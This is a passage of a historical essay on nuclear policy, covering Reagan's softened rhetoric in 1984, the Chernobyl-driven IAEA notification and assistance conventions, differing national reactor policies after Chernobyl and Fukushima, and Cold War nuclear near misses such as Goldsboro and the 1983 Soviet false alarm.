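Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan did not reverse his position. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons since the 1940s and distrusted a policy that relied on the threat of mutual destruction. As President he talked about abolishing them, and when he announced SDI he said he hoped to make them "impotent and obsolete". At Reykjavik he came close to agreeing to abolition but refused to confine SDI to the laboratory. Lettow's account explains why Reagan accepted deep cuts that alarmed many of his own advisers, but not why he waited until 1984 to soften his language.

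Shultz's plans fit that timing better. He became Secretary of State in July 1982, and in January 1983 he sent Reagan a programme for more regular talks with Moscow. The following month he arranged the meeting with Dobrynin. Jack Matlock, a diplomat who had served in Moscow, joined the National Security Council staff in mid-1983 to prepare for negotiations. The shooting down of the airliner then set the effort back. On 18 November, two days before the film aired, Shultz and Reagan discussed a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open new channels. Matlock later helped write the January 1984 speech.

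Shultz and Matlock were advocates inside the government with access to the President and a plan that predated the autumn's events, so the evidence that they influenced the speech is stronger than the evidence that the film did. The events may have helped them win arguments with hard-liners at the Pentagon and the CIA.

### Voters and allies

Reagan also had political reasons to sound less warlike. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser from October 1983, later recalled that the White House saw the freeze movement as a serious threat to congressional support for new weapons. Reagan's statement that nobody could win a nuclear war came about five weeks after Kennedy introduced his resolution. The campaign is therefore more likely than the film to have changed what Reagan said, although its effect began in 1982.

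The allies also pressed Reagan. NATO had decided in December 1979 to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate about Soviet ones. Huge crowds marched against the missiles in October 1983, and governments that had agreed to host the missiles needed to show that Washington was trying to negotiate. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and Reagan's closest ally, was also coming to favour more contact with Moscow.

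Reagan went further toward arms reduction after winning 49 states in November 1984, which suggests that he was not only worried about votes. The coming election had still given his advisers good reason to want a speech about peace in January 1984.

### Gorbachev

Reagan's change of tone did not produce an agreement. Andropov died in February 1984, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was ill for most of his year in office. New arms talks did not begin until March 1985, the month Gorbachev took over.

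Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and thought Soviet security depended partly on making other countries feel safe. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and the Chernobyl accident that April strengthened his fear of them. At Reykjavik he still insisted that any deal on missiles in Europe include limits on SDI. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and in July he also agreed to give up the remaining missiles in Asia.

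The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, including 1,846 Soviet missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice, something Khrushchev would never have allowed. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

The treaty depended more on Gorbachev's concessions than on the events of autumn 1983. Reagan contributed by believing that Gorbachev was serious when many Republicans did not. His own beliefs and three years of Shultz's diplomacy had prepared him to do that. The film may have made him feel the danger more strongly, but the treaty is easy to explain without it.

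### Why reductions and not a freeze

The freeze campaign had a written proposal, a national organisation and the support of most Americans, but neither the President nor a majority of the Senate supported it. Reagan believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in important weapons and that a freeze would make that lead permanent. Jackson argued that freezing first would leave Western Europe "naked", because the Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles and the American missiles had not yet arrived.

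Forsberg's text also worked better on a ballot than in a negotiation. Its simplicity helped attract millions of supporters, but the text left the hardest details for later, such as how inspectors would check factories and which aircraft counted. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* could therefore call it a "false answer" to real problems. Supporters could reply that no government negotiates from a finished treaty, and that experts could have settled the details if Reagan had wanted a freeze.

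The United States had already proposed the zero option, under which the Soviet Union would give up missiles it had built and the United States would cancel missiles it had only planned. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who promoted it, knew how unlikely Moscow was to accept, and critics thought he had chosen it for that reason. The offer remained available for six years until a Soviet leader accepted it. By then the United States had missiles in Europe to trade, including the Pershing IIs that a freeze in 1982 would have kept out.

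## How did Chernobyl lead to two conventions within five months?

On 26 April 1986, a power reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Exactly five months later, governments meeting in Vienna adopted one treaty on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and another on helping a country that has had one. Much of the treaties' content came from non-binding guidelines that experts had written on both subjects shortly before the accident.

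### The explosion and the Soviet silence

The Chernobyl reactor had a dangerous design. Its cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going, so the reaction sped up when the water turned to steam. On the night of the accident, the operators ran the reactor at low power to test its emergency electricity supply, and withdrew nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the shutdown button, the rods began to move back in, and their graphite tips at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. Power surged, and the steam blew the reactor apart. The reactor had no containment building like the one that had held the radioactive material at Three Mile Island.

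The wrecked reactor released radioactive material for about ten days. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months, most of them firemen and plant staff. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, many after drinking contaminated milk. In 2005 United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die of cancer caused by the accident. Estimates for all of Europe are much higher because they include the effects of very small doses, as Pauling's had for fallout.

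Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on 27 April but did not warn other countries. The next morning a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor, then worked out from the wind that the source was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet news agency acknowledged an accident in a few sentences. So outside the Soviet Union, the public and most officials learned of it at nearly the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires.

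### From Tokyo to Vienna

On 5 May the leaders of seven industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, pointed out that the Soviet government had failed to provide information promptly, and called for an international convention that would commit countries to report nuclear accidents. That week Hans Blix, the director of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), visited the Soviet Union at its government's invitation and flew over the reactor by helicopter. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. On 14 May Gorbachev spoke about the accident on television for the first time and proposed an international system for safe nuclear power, including prompt warnings of accidents.

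The IAEA's board met a week later and asked government experts to draft two agreements urgently, taking the agency's existing guidelines into account (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). The agency's staff prepared working drafts. Experts from 62 countries began work on 21 July and agreed on both texts on 15 August (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). At a review meeting in Vienna in the last week of August, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov described the accident in unexpected detail, though it blamed the operators much more than the reactor's designers.

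A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September. Each needed the consent of only three countries to take effect, and a country could consent just by signing. The notification convention was therefore in force by 27 October, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

### Why the guidelines were not binding

By 1986, the idea of agreeing on help in advance was more than twenty years old. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces it to a 1963 agreement between four Nordic countries and the IAEA, and to model agreements the agency circulated in 1967. At the agency's General Conference in 1979, the year of Three Mile Island, Austria complained that the IAEA gave too little attention to accidents that crossed borders.

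The United States began pressing for a binding convention on assistance in 1981. Three Mile Island had shown how much help a serious accident might require, when the technical staff on site grew from 10 to almost 2,000 in two weeks. In a 1982 survey, 44 of 56 countries told the IAEA that they might need outside help after a major accident. American companies had designed most of the world's reactors, so other countries were likely to ask for American help. But Washington worried about who would pay if foreign experts gave bad advice, and whether a local court could seize their equipment.

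*International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, explains why the American proposal for a convention failed. Some European governments doubted that a convention was needed. Others worried about open-ended liability, or thought a treaty would intrude on how they regulated their own reactors. Experts who met in June 1982 accepted the substance of the proposal but recommended putting it in an information circular, because a treaty could take years. The agency published guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on cross-border accidents a year later.

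In May 1985 the State Department told the auditors that it saw "no prospect of an imminent change in this situation". The auditors published their report seven months before Chernobyl.

### What the conventions took from the guidelines

The table compares the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) with the two treaties. The Centre for International Law provides the texts of both treaties, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

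| Subject | Guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Conventions, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | A release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same wording |
| What to report | The facility, the time and nature of the accident, the release, the weather, radiation readings and protective measures | The same items, plus the cause and the expected behaviour of the release |
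| Use of the information | Recipients keep it confidential | Recipients use it freely unless the sender provides it in confidence |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Emergency planning | Neighbours prepare and test plans together | No duty to plan together |
| Control of foreign helpers | The country asking for help has overall control, and the team's own leader directs its work | The same |
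| Cost of help | The country asking for help pays, unless both agree otherwise | Helpers may charge or help for free, and must consider the needs of developing countries |
| Claims for damage | The country asking for help deals with claims against the helpers | The same, except for wilful misconduct, and countries may opt out |
| Duty to help | None | Countries must answer a request promptly but may refuse it |

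The list of facts to report follows the 1985 guidelines almost item by item, and the board had told the drafters to use them. This is much better evidence of influence than a general resemblance. The Soviet Union and the United States had both sent experts to the meetings of 1982 and 1984, so both were already familiar with these ideas.

The assistance convention also suggests that having a text ready affected what governments adopted. Chernobyl had mainly exposed a failure to warn. Moscow asked Swedish and West German experts for advice on the fire and turned down an American offer of help. Legal liability had little to do with either decision. Governments still adopted detailed rules on immunity and compensation, which the United States had wanted since 1981. Argentina's delegate objected that these rules protected the countries giving help more than the country that needed it.

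The drafters also dropped useful parts of the 1985 guidelines. Under those guidelines, a government would notify its neighbour when a plant's emergency plan called for alerting authorities outside the plant and the planning zone crossed the border. The convention has no such definite trigger for notification and does not require joint exercises. Iran proposed mentioning advance planning in the convention, but the United States opposed this.

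### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The hardest dispute in the drafting was over nuclear weapons. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted countries to report any nuclear accident that could affect others, because neighbours would need to protect themselves from the radiation whatever its source. India's delegate added that if weapons were as safe as their owners said, the owners would have almost nothing to report.

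Until the day before the final meeting, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. He cited national security and argued that weapons accidents were not a large enough danger to the public. The compromise was a new Article 3, under which countries "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty to notify does not cover. That duty covers military reactors, including those on submarines, but not weapons or weapons tests. All five nuclear-armed members of the Security Council said they were willing to report weapons accidents voluntarily.

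The negotiators had a precedent for going further. France had promised Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981 to share information about any event that could have radiation effects across the border, except military secrets.

The notification convention also lets the country that had the accident judge whether it is serious enough to report. It does not define "radiological safety significance" or set a deadline in hours for reporting "forthwith". Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that a country should have to notify others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own people. Under that rule, the Soviet Union would have had to warn other countries when it evacuated Pripyat, the day before the alarm at Forsmark. Some delegates said the proposal went beyond the experts' mandate, and it failed.

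Neither convention makes a country pay for the damage its accident causes abroad. Luxembourg, which had a large French nuclear plant near its border, pointed out that a country could even cause an accident and then charge its neighbour for help dealing with it.

### Why governments acted so quickly

Governments acted in 1986 because of the accident. The guidelines had already existed for more than a year without becoming law. Radioactive material had reached countries on both sides of the Cold War, and their governments had to decide within days whether milk and vegetables were safe. Three Mile Island had released very little radioactive material and harmed no other country, and the IAEA had responded mainly with guidelines and with teams that inspected plants on request.

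The Option Space attributes most of the speed to the IAEA, which had technical experts, treaty lawyers and a building where Soviet and American officials already met. By comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its supporters rushed it through a special process outside the usual forums. The comparison is a little unfair because the landmine treaty required armies to give up a weapon. But the agency did save governments from arguing over where to meet and who could attend. The Soviet Union had also begun to discuss accidents through the agency. In 1983 it reported a serious fire at its Armenian nuclear plant to a meeting of the IAEA and a Western nuclear agency.

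The conventions also cost governments very little. Belgium, Brazil and the United States noted with approval, or insisted, that the agency would need no extra money. Countries with nuclear plants had a reason to want a quick agreement. Italy's delegate said it would be hard to keep developing nuclear power without public support, and several others hoped the conventions would restore confidence in it.

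Several governments and officials acted as policy entrepreneurs. Australia proposed both agreements in early May, West Germany pressed for the special sessions, and Blix persuaded the Soviet government to cooperate. Gorbachev had his own reasons to support the conventions, since the Soviet silence in late April had embarrassed him and he was promising greater openness.

Without the guidelines, governments would probably still have agreed on a treaty requiring them to warn one another, because it is short and the Tokyo leaders had asked for it within ten days of the accident. The assistance convention would probably have taken longer, because experts had needed two rounds of meetings in 1982 and 1983 to work out its rules on costs and claims.

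### Safer reactors took longer

A duty to report accidents does not prevent them. Governments also had texts on prevention ready. The IAEA had been publishing voluntary codes and guides on reactor safety since the 1970s, but governments did not make these binding in 1986. Instead, the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the September session, reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants.

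After Chernobyl, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted binding rules in 1986 on warning and help in nuclear accidents, but none on the design or operation of reactors. Binding safety standards could have forced governments to rebuild or close plants that supplied much of their electricity. They would also have let foreigners judge national regulators, which several governments had resisted in the early 1980s.

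The companies and state bodies that ran reactors acted first, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. They modelled it on the American industry's INPO. WANO sends teams to visit plants and advise managers, but it keeps their reports confidential and cannot close a plant.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and took effect in 1996. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the old reactors it had left in poorer countries. The convention requires each member to have a safety law and an independent regulator. Every three years, members submit reports on their own plants for the others to question. If an unsafe plant cannot be improved, the country should close it as soon as practicable, but may take its need for electricity into account. The convention sets no detailed technical standards and imposes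 no penalties.

Governments did even less after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, suggested that the agency check the safety of randomly chosen reactors. Several countries objected, and the action plan that governments adopted that September only encouraged them to invite inspectors. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and that older ones be improved towards the same goal. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration of principles with no legal force.

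Fukushima was as severe as Chernobyl on the IAEA's accident scale, and the agency was larger and more experienced than in 1986. But most of the damage was in Japan, and the proposed reforms would have imposed real costs on other countries. The agency's size and experience were evidently not enough to overcome these obstacles.

### Gorbachev and nuclear war

In his speech of 14 May 1986, Gorbachev connected the accident with nuclear weapons. He extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, which had begun the previous August, and offered to meet Reagan, in Hiroshima if necessary, to agree on a test ban. Reagan did not accept. Twenty years later, Gorbachev wrote that Chernobyl had made it much easier to imagine the effects of a nuclear bomb. Experts had told him that a single large Soviet missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General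 Staff in 1986, also recalled that the accident had made nuclear danger seem real rather than abstract.

These are recollections, and people tend to give dramatic events a large place in their memoirs. The speech is better evidence because Gorbachev gave it within three weeks of the explosion. But he had stopped testing and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons before the accident, so Chernobyl probably strengthened a conviction he already held.

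### How countries have used the conventions

Brazil asked for help under the assistance convention in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open a radiotherapy machine and spread radioactive caesium among their families and neighbours. Four people died. The IAEA has since built a register of national teams and equipment that it can call on when a country asks for help.

The notification convention has worked less well when a government would rather not report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in amounts too small to endanger people there. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and no country ever reported a release.

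Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created a situation the drafters had hardly discussed. Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site on the first day and the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, a week later. Ukraine reported both events to the IAEA and asked for radiation monitors, generators and other equipment, and the agency arranged for other countries to send them. The IAEA also stationed its own experts at Zaporizhzhia from September 2022, which neither convention provides for.

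Australia said in 1986 that it understood "accident" to include sabotage and terrorist attacks, but the convention does not mention sabotage, terrorism or war. The duty to notify falls on the country with "jurisdiction or control" over a plant. At Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine has legal jurisdiction while Russia has physical control, so each could argue that the other should report a release.

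## Why did the same reactor accident change policy in some countries and not in others?

After Chernobyl, European governments agreed on two conventions but made very different decisions about their own reactors. Italy gave up nuclear power, Sweden set and then abandoned dates for closing two reactors, West Germany did not change its nuclear law, and France kept building reactors. Governments differed just as much after Fukushima in 2011. Comparing countries after a single accident is the closest historians of nuclear power can get to a controlled experiment, because the shock is roughly the same for each country.

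The 1986 Chernobyl accident did not expose every country to the same amount of radiation. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, cite figures showing that average doses in the first year were high in Italy, lower in West Germany and Sweden, and lower still in France. But in the first weeks nobody knew where rain would next bring down fallout, and radiation levels in parts of France reached up to 400 times normal. Official advice varied much more than the danger did. At Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities told children to keep off the grass and farmers left their lettuces in the ground, while French officials across the bridge in Strasbourg declared similar lettuces harmless.

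### West Germany, France and Italy after Chernobyl

Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in four countries from 1975 to 1989, using reports from a national newspaper in each. After Chernobyl, antinuclear protest rose sharply in West Germany and modestly in Switzerland. It hardly grew in France and did not grow at all in the Netherlands, where the government had quickly postponed a decision on two new plants because an election was near.

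Of the four countries, West Germany had the movement that was most ready to respond to the accident. Campaigners were already fighting a plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, that was to reprocess used reactor fuel. About 80,000 people had demonstrated against it less than a month before the accident. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had opposed the plant since 1984, and the Greens had held seats in the federal parliament since 1983.

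West Germany still did not pass a new law. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats continued to support nuclear power, and a large new reactor at Brokdorf started up that autumn. Kelly, in *Cascading Failures, Course Reversals, and Closures*, finds no change to the Atomic Energy Act. The government did create an environment ministry. In Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood chance even without Chernobyl*, the historian Karena Kalmbach attributes this to the confusion among the German states after the accident.

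The accident had a larger effect on the Social Democrats, who resolved that year to phase out nuclear power within ten years. They did not return to national office until 1998, but they ran North Rhine-Westphalia, where they refused to license a finished experimental reactor at Kalkar that had cost seven billion marks.

The French antinuclear movement had been weak since the Socialists took office in 1981, and every major party supported nuclear power. *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* had already pointed out that French protesters were as numerous as those elsewhere but could not influence policy through the courts, the parties or local government. By 1988 reactors supplied 70 per cent of France's electricity, slightly more than the government had planned in 1974.

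Italy's nuclear programme was in trouble long before Chernobyl, according to the national histories in Kirchhof (2020), *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*. The government had planned up to 20 reactors by 1985, but towns and regions kept refusing sites, and two towns in Lombardy voted against plants in 1984 and 1985. On 20 March 1986 the government approved a smaller plan. The Communist Party, by far the largest party on the left, had supported the programme, but an antinuclear motion won many votes at its congress in April, two weeks before the accident.

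Campaigners began collecting signatures for a referendum in July 1986. Italian law lets 500,000 voters force a vote on repealing all or part of a law, but they cannot use it to propose a new one. The questions of November 1987 therefore did not ask whether Italy should have nuclear power:

- 80.6 per cent voted to end the central government's power to choose a site when local authorities did not.
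- 79.7 per cent voted to end payments to towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants.
- 71.9 per cent voted to stop the state electricity company from joining nuclear projects abroad.

None of these votes required a reactor to close, but the parties chose to read them as a rejection of nuclear power, and Italy had permanently closed its last plants by 1990.

Koopmans and Duyvendak think that the success of anti-nuclear movements shaped public opinion more than opinion shaped their success. In 1978 slightly more French people thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than thought it worthwhile, while Italians favoured it by 24 percentage points. By 1987 the French narrowly favoured it and Italians opposed it by 46 points. They argue that people stop seeing something as a problem when they have no chance of changing it. This explanation fits France well but Italy less well, because Italian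 opinion had turned before the final decision to close the plants, and Chernobyl came between the two surveys.

### Nohrstedt's studies of Sweden

Sweden made a bigger decision after Three Mile Island than after Chernobyl, although it received heavy fallout from Chernobyl and none from Three Mile Island. By 1979 the Centre Party and the Communists opposed nuclear power, and at the start of March a national campaign had begun collecting signatures for a referendum. On 4 April, a week after the American accident, Olof Palme, the leader of the Social Democrats, dropped his opposition to a referendum. According to a study by Löfstedt, quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *April 4, 1979* (2026), Palme feared losing antinuclear voters to the Centre Party in that September's election. The other parties agreed to a referendum within hours.

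The campaigners got their referendum, but they had expected a choice between closing the reactors and building more. The parties that favoured nuclear power instead offered two nearly identical options, both of which promised to phase it out eventually but would first raise the number of reactors from six to twelve. In March 1980 these options won 58 per cent of the vote between them, against 38.7 per cent for closing the six reactors within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing all twelve, and the companies finished building the other six.

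The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt examined both episodes in his dissertation, *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft*. He started from the theory of advocacy coalitions and compared three explanations of what a government does after a crisis:

1. The crisis strengthens a minority coalition, which then forces a change.
2. Policy makers learn something from the event and revise their beliefs.
3. Party leaders act strategically, for example to protect their votes or hold a coalition together.

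For 1979, he used internal government documents and other records, and concluded that strategy explained the decision to hold a referendum better than learning did. The timing supports this conclusion, because Palme changed his position before anyone knew how badly the reactor was damaged.

Chernobyl gave Swedes more reason to be afraid. Reindeer herders had to discard about 80 per cent of their animals in the following year, and 10,000 people marched in Stockholm. A government commission reported after four months that a comparable release from a Swedish reactor was still extremely unlikely, and that closing the reactors at once would badly hurt the economy. Using newly released government papers, Nohrstedt found that learning and strategy together explained the government's decision against a faster phase-out better than the strength of the antinuclear side alone.

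Ministers are more likely to write down an argument about safety than a worry about votes. Evidence of electoral strategy in government papers is therefore especially convincing, while evidence that ministers learned from the accident may partly reflect what officials thought proper to record.

The Social Democratic government made one concession, a plan to close one reactor in 1995 and another in 1996. Parliament approved the plan in 1988, and the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, called the decision irreversible. Trade unions, which were powerful in her party, objected that higher electricity prices would lead to job losses. The prime minister gave responsibility for energy to a union leader, and in 1991 three parties agreed to drop the closure dates.

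### Germany in 2011

The Social Democrats and Greens won the German election of 1998. They agreed with the electricity companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and made the agreement law in 2002. The law banned new plants and let each existing reactor produce a fixed amount of electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats returned to power in 2009, and in the autumn of 2010 they gave older reactors eight more years and newer ones fourteen.

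The extension revived the antinuclear movement. On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami struck Fukushima, about 60,000 people formed a human chain from the Neckarwestheim plant to Stuttgart. They had planned the protest before the accident, as part of the campaign for the state election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March.

On 14 March Chancellor Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, suspended the extension for three months. The next day she and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants took the seven oldest reactors out of service, and an eighth was already shut down. Her party still lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 per cent and led a state government for the first time. On 30 June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022.

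Kirchhof gives the closing dates under all three plans. Six of the 17 reactors show the pattern:

| Reactor | Expected under the first phase-out | After the 2010 extension | After Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | 2008 | 2016 | 2011 |
| Unterweser | 2012 | 2020 | 2011 |
| Krümmel | 2016 | 2030 | 2011 |
| Grohnde | 2017 | 2031 | 2021 |
| Brokdorf | 2019 | 2033 | 2021 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | 2022 | 2036 | 2022 |

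Merkel's phase-out sharply reversed Germany's 2010 policy, but it differed little from the 2002 law except that it gave most reactors fixed closing dates. Under the 2002 law, seven of the eight reactors that closed at once had been expected to close by 2012, and none of the other nine received a date earlier than the one expected then. Merkel could move so fast because her opponents had already written, negotiated and passed a phase-out. However, the companies had planned on the extra years granted in 2010, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

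Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. That would count as learning in Nohrstedt's terms, but the government's reactor safety advisers reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts. Leaked minutes also provide some direct evidence of strategy. According to them, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told industrialists on 14 March that the coming elections were behind the suspension. The industry federation said the minutes were wrong. Merkel may well have meant what she said, but she also had an electoral motive.

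### Japan and Britain after Fukushima

Japan had no earlier phase-out to return to. In 2010 its government planned to get about half the country's electricity from reactors by 2030. The two largest parties both supported nuclear power, and most opposition was local. After the accident, reactors shut down one by one for routine inspections, and local leaders were reluctant to let them restart. By May 2012 none was running, although no law banned them.

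Large crowds protested outside the prime minister's office that summer. In September 2012, eighteen months after the accident, the government announced a goal of ending nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but the cabinet did not formally adopt it. The governing party lost the election that December to the Liberal Democrats, who had built up the industry over decades and soon abandoned the goal.

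Britain continued to support new reactors after Fukushima. The Labour government had adopted that policy in 2008, and the Conservatives agreed with it. The Liberal Democrats disagreed, but when they joined the Conservatives in government in 2010 they promised not to block it. The chief nuclear inspector reported in May 2011 that Fukushima gave no reason to restrict British plants. Two months later the House of Commons approved a policy that named eight sites for new plants.

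Kalmbach notes in *The Meanings of a Disaster* that Britain and France were the only countries in Western Europe with their own nuclear weapons, and that their civil programmes grew out of the military ones and inherited their secrecy. Both governments therefore had military interests to protect as well as their electricity supply.

### How long the decisions lasted

| Country | Decision after the accident | What followed | Position in 2025–26 |
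|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Closed all plants by 1990 | A 2009 law allowed new reactors, but about 94 per cent of voters rejected the programme in June 2011 | In October 2025 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to allow new reactors |
| Sweden | Phase-out by 2010, with two closures in the mid-1990s | Two reactors closed in 1999 and 2005, and parliament allowed replacements in 2010 | No limit on the number of reactors since 2024, and state aid for new ones since August 2025 |
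| Germany | Closed eight reactors in 2011 and the rest by 2022 | A gas shortage kept the last three open until April 2023 | No working power reactors, and a ban on licensing new ones |
| Japan | No nuclear power by the end of the 2030s | A new government dropped the goal, and restarts began in 2015 | A plan of February 2025 aims for about 20 per cent of electricity from reactors in 2040 |

Decisions that closed reactors lasted longer than promises to close them later. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but companies were already dismantling the plants. Most of Japan's reactors had stood idle, so their owners could restart them. Also in January 2026, the owner of the wrecked Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's first restart since the accident.

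Swedish governments had thirty years to reconsider the 2010 deadline for phasing out nuclear power. Bergenäs, in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, dates the reversal to February 2009, when the governing parties agreed to allow new reactors. Even the two closures made little difference to the supply because, as Lönnroth (2006) explains in *Tjernobyl plus 20*, the owners of the other plants largely replaced the lost capacity by expanding their own. In *The Will of the People?*, Sören Holmberg and Per Hedberg trace Sweden's repeated changes of policy to party competition and changes of government. Most Swedish parties have switched sides at least once. Pawlik and Zylka (2026), in *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance*, cite the January 2023 announcement that the government wanted to allow reactors in more places.

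### Preparation and other national differences

Preparation explains the speed and form of these decisions better than their direction. Germany could return to an old law and needed less than four months, while Japan took eighteen months to produce a target. Italian campaigners had no phase-out bill, but they had a legal way to force a vote. In Sweden, the March 1979 petition gave Palme a demand he could accept within a week, though his party and its rivals then wrote the ballot to suit themselves.

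The West German anti-nuclear movement was well prepared in 1986 but changed no national law because it had no ally in the federal government. A ready plan can also protect existing policy. After Chernobyl, Swedish ministers could tell frightened voters that the reactors were already due to close by 2010, which may have made it easier to refuse to close them sooner.

Many other differences between the countries could account for the results. Nuclear power supplied very little of Italy's electricity in 1986, about half of Sweden's and well over half of France's, so closing the plants would have cost Italy far less. Germany had a state election sixteen days after Fukushima. Its voting system gave the Greens seats, and its federal structure let opponents of nuclear power run state governments. Britain and France had weapons programmes. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of so many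 possible causes.

Preparation also resulted partly from the same politics. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that movements grew where parties, courts and officials gave them a chance of winning. The student thesis *Atomkraft Nein Danke* makes a related point about Germany, where people had fought bitterly over nuclear power since the mid-1970s. The phase-out law was ready in 2011 because many Germans had for decades wanted to close the reactors, and Germany might have closed them after Fukushima even without a law ready.

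## Why did nuclear near misses open so few windows?

Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 because of an accident in Japan, but several mishaps that could have exploded a hydrogen bomb or started a war led to no decision on that scale. A near miss is an event that could have caused a nuclear detonation, launch or war but did not. It gives advocates a serious danger to point to but little or no damage. The table compares seven near misses with the bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, and Thule, Greenland, which scattered plutonium on foreign territory.

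| Event | When the public learned of it | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro bomber crash, January 1961 | At once, but not how close a bomb came to exploding | Three airmen dead |
| Submarine B-59, October 1962 | Mostly in 2002 | None |
| Palomares bomber crash, January 1966 | At once | Seven airmen dead, plutonium on farmland |
| Thule bomber crash, January 1968 | At once | One airman dead, plutonium on sea ice |
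| American false alarm, November 1979 | Within two days | None |
| American false alarms, June 1980 | Within days | None |
| Damascus missile explosion, September 1980 | At once | One airman dead, 21 people injured |
| Soviet false alarm, September 1983 | In the 1990s | None |
| Norwegian research rocket, January 1995 | Within about a day | None |

### How close did they come?

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Declassified reports in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that the breakup pulled out safety pins that the crew would normally have removed, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to an explosion. One came down by parachute almost intact, and only its arming switch, still set to "safe", prevented it from exploding. The other fell freely, so its timer never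 started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside the switch.

Newspapers reported the 1961 crash in North Carolina and the bombs, but the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion (A+E Networks, *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*). In a secret 1969 memo, Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote that one "low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe. The writer Eric Schlosser found the memo while researching a book and gave it to *The Guardian* 52 years after the crash (Connecticut Public, 2013). The switch worked in this case, but the same kind had failed in other incidents, which makes Jones's view more convincing.

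The danger aboard the submarine B-59 is harder to judge. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov said a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this account.

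On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signaled the launch of five American missiles, apparently because sunlight on clouds looked like rocket flames to its sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more missiles. His superiors could have checked ground radars, which showed nothing, so the Soviet Union might not have launched even if he had reported an attack.

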